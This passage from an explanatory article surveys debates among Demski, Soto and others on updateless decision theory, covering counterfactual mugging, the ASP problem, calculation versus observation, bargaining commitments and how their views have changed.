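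Rarity excuses some losses better than others. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases by who gains when an agent sets information aside. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays gives up money to benefit another possible self in a world it no longer believes is real, and whether this is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior. In ASP, the agent that sticks to one box is itself better off, so it can recognize the better strategy without weighing one possible self against another.

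A reader objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both ASP and counterfactual mugging. An agent that has calculated "two boxes" and takes one box anyway doesn't become rich. It makes its apparent situation impossible, whereas the agent that pays in counterfactual mugging still exists afterwards with less money. Demski agreed that the problems could be seen this way, but replied that ruling out a world is a definite improvement in ASP and an uncertain gamble in counterfactual mugging.

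He noted that some decision theories succeed in problems like ASP without paying in counterfactual mugging. An agent could therefore accept the loss in the gamble on pi without giving up nearly $1,000,000 in ASP, whereas the commenter's rule accepts both losses.

The commenter suggested that an agent could sometimes avoid them by committing itself, for example by building another agent. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose the commitment before it had thought much, so it might choose badly. In ASP, an agent that updates on calculations still needs good early judgment, because it has to build a one-boxing successor before it works out the prediction.

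Wyeth favours a similar approach, in which an agent that follows evidential decision theory uses everything it currently knows to choose its commitments. Such an agent should do well in any Newcomb-like problem it anticipates. It may have to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should commit itself, which would make its commitments better informed, but in ASP the delay could make it miss the reward. Wyeth also acknowledges that an agent free to modify itself from the start might do so when it knows almost nothing.

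### Where calculation ends and observation begins

Soto had two objections to treating calculations and observations differently. First, he doubted that there is a sharp distinction between them. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued against a sharp boundary between statements that are true because of their meaning and those that depend on experience. Soto wasn't sure this problem would matter in practice.

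The commenter saw no such difficulty. If an agent has a prior over possible universes and a channel for receiving observations, then whatever comes through the channel is an observation and whatever the agent works out internally is a calculation. Another participant based the distinction on what an agent with unlimited computing power could still learn. Such an agent can learn from a new observation because several consistent worlds can fit what it has observed so far. But a mathematical question has only one possible answer, which the agent could work out for itself.

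Suppose a second computer runs the predictor's program and displays the output on a screen, and the agent reads it through a camera. These definitions then lead to different choices. Under the first, the output is an observation, so the agent does not update on it and takes one box. Under the second, it is the answer to a mathematical question, so the agent updates on it and takes both boxes. If the predictor can foresee which definition the agent uses, the agent receives $1,000,000 under the first and $1,000 under the second.

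The first definition is clear enough to program, but it makes the agent's payoff depend on where the calculation takes place. An agent that used it could earn an extra $999,000 by having another machine run the program and not repeating the calculation itself. That dependence is hard to justify as a principle of rational choice, since the agent learns the same fact either way.

Soto's second objection was that other agents may not follow the same rule. If an agent could be sure that nobody else would exploit what it calculates, it could safely update on its calculations too. But others may start with different beliefs and commit early. The commenter asked why this should matter, and wanted an example of bargaining in which it helps to be updateless about logic.

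In the game of dividing $10, a powerful agent that treats its human opponent's claim of $9 as settled gets only $1. Suppose instead that the agent claims $5 whatever it calculates, and that the opponent foresees this with probability *q* and also claims $5. Otherwise the opponent claims $9 and both get nothing. The firm agent then gets $5*q* on average, which is more than $1 if *q* is above 0.2. An agent that updates on every calculation can't make this gain, however high *q* is.

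But if two agents each firmly claim $6, both get nothing, like the two delegates that each claimed $9. An agent that updated on the other's claim would at least get $4. Soto thinks agents with different early beliefs could easily miscoordinate like this, so the example supports him against both Yudkowsky and the commenter.

### How Demski's and Soto's views have changed

Demski came close to the commenter's rule in 2019. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he wrote that updatelessness still seemed worthwhile for empirical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a coin, but didn't seem to make sense for logical uncertainty. Agents usually learn to coordinate through experience, or by imagining repeated encounters, and both involve updating. An updateless agent has to fix its policy before it learns how the others will behave.

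He was uncomfortable with this conclusion because he felt intuitively that the two kinds of uncertainty should not be cleanly divided. He considered the possibility of an agent that learns to be updateless. Its designers would specify which problems it should eventually get right, rather than rely on a fixed prior.

By 2024, Demski thought observations raised a similar difficulty. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a predictor that tosses a coin once and then returns every week. If the coin landed tails, the predictor asks for $100 each time. If it landed heads, the predictor pays $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid. An updateless agent with a 50% prior pays every week forever. Demski expected many readers to doubt this policy after a hundred weeks, and to doubt it more if the predictor used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

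He suggested treating the two outcomes as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent starts with $500, the predictor comes five times, and the agent maximizes the product of the amounts it would end up with in the two cases.

| Times the agent pays | Money left after tails | Money after heads | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
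| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | $25,250 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes its average pays all five times, but one that maximizes the product pays twice. The second agent gets part of the benefit of being updateless without losing everything if the coin lands tails.

Soto began working with Demski hoping to combine the benefits of updating with those of not updating, but he came to think that this was impossible by definition. Demski answered that an agent can get some of each benefit. Soto replied that this is possible only across several decisions, because in any single decision the agent either lets a piece of information change its choice or doesn't. Demski thought that the two views were compatible, since his was mainly about repeated situations. ASP is a single decision,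 so Demski's compromise gives less guidance there.

Soto proposes his own compromise, which he thinks describes real agents better than complete updatelessness does. A small reasoner recommends policies to a large one, as in policy selection, but the small reasoner also keeps learning, much more slowly than the large one. The policy therefore lasts a long time but not for ever. In ASP, such an agent could take one box until its small reasoner worked out the prediction.

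Demski no longer accepts the division he proposed in 2019. In their 2025 paper, he and his colleagues want an agent to treat uncertainty about calculations much as an updateless agent treats uncertainty about observations, and to act as if it had updated whenever that helps. His later essay *Coherent Care* argues against theories that always update but leaves room for some updating. LessWrong's summary of open-minded updatelessness, which he last edited in May 2026, still describes the combination as a goal.

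Demski and Soto now disagree mainly about what kind of research could help. Soto thinks that since no solution works for every prior, researchers should study the beliefs and environments that humans and AI systems actually have, even if the work is messy. Demski expects a general theory to be useful even if it starts from simplifying assumptions, because much of such a theory often still holds when the assumptions become more realistic. He compares this to Newton's theory of gravity, which in practice makes most of the same predictions as general relativity.
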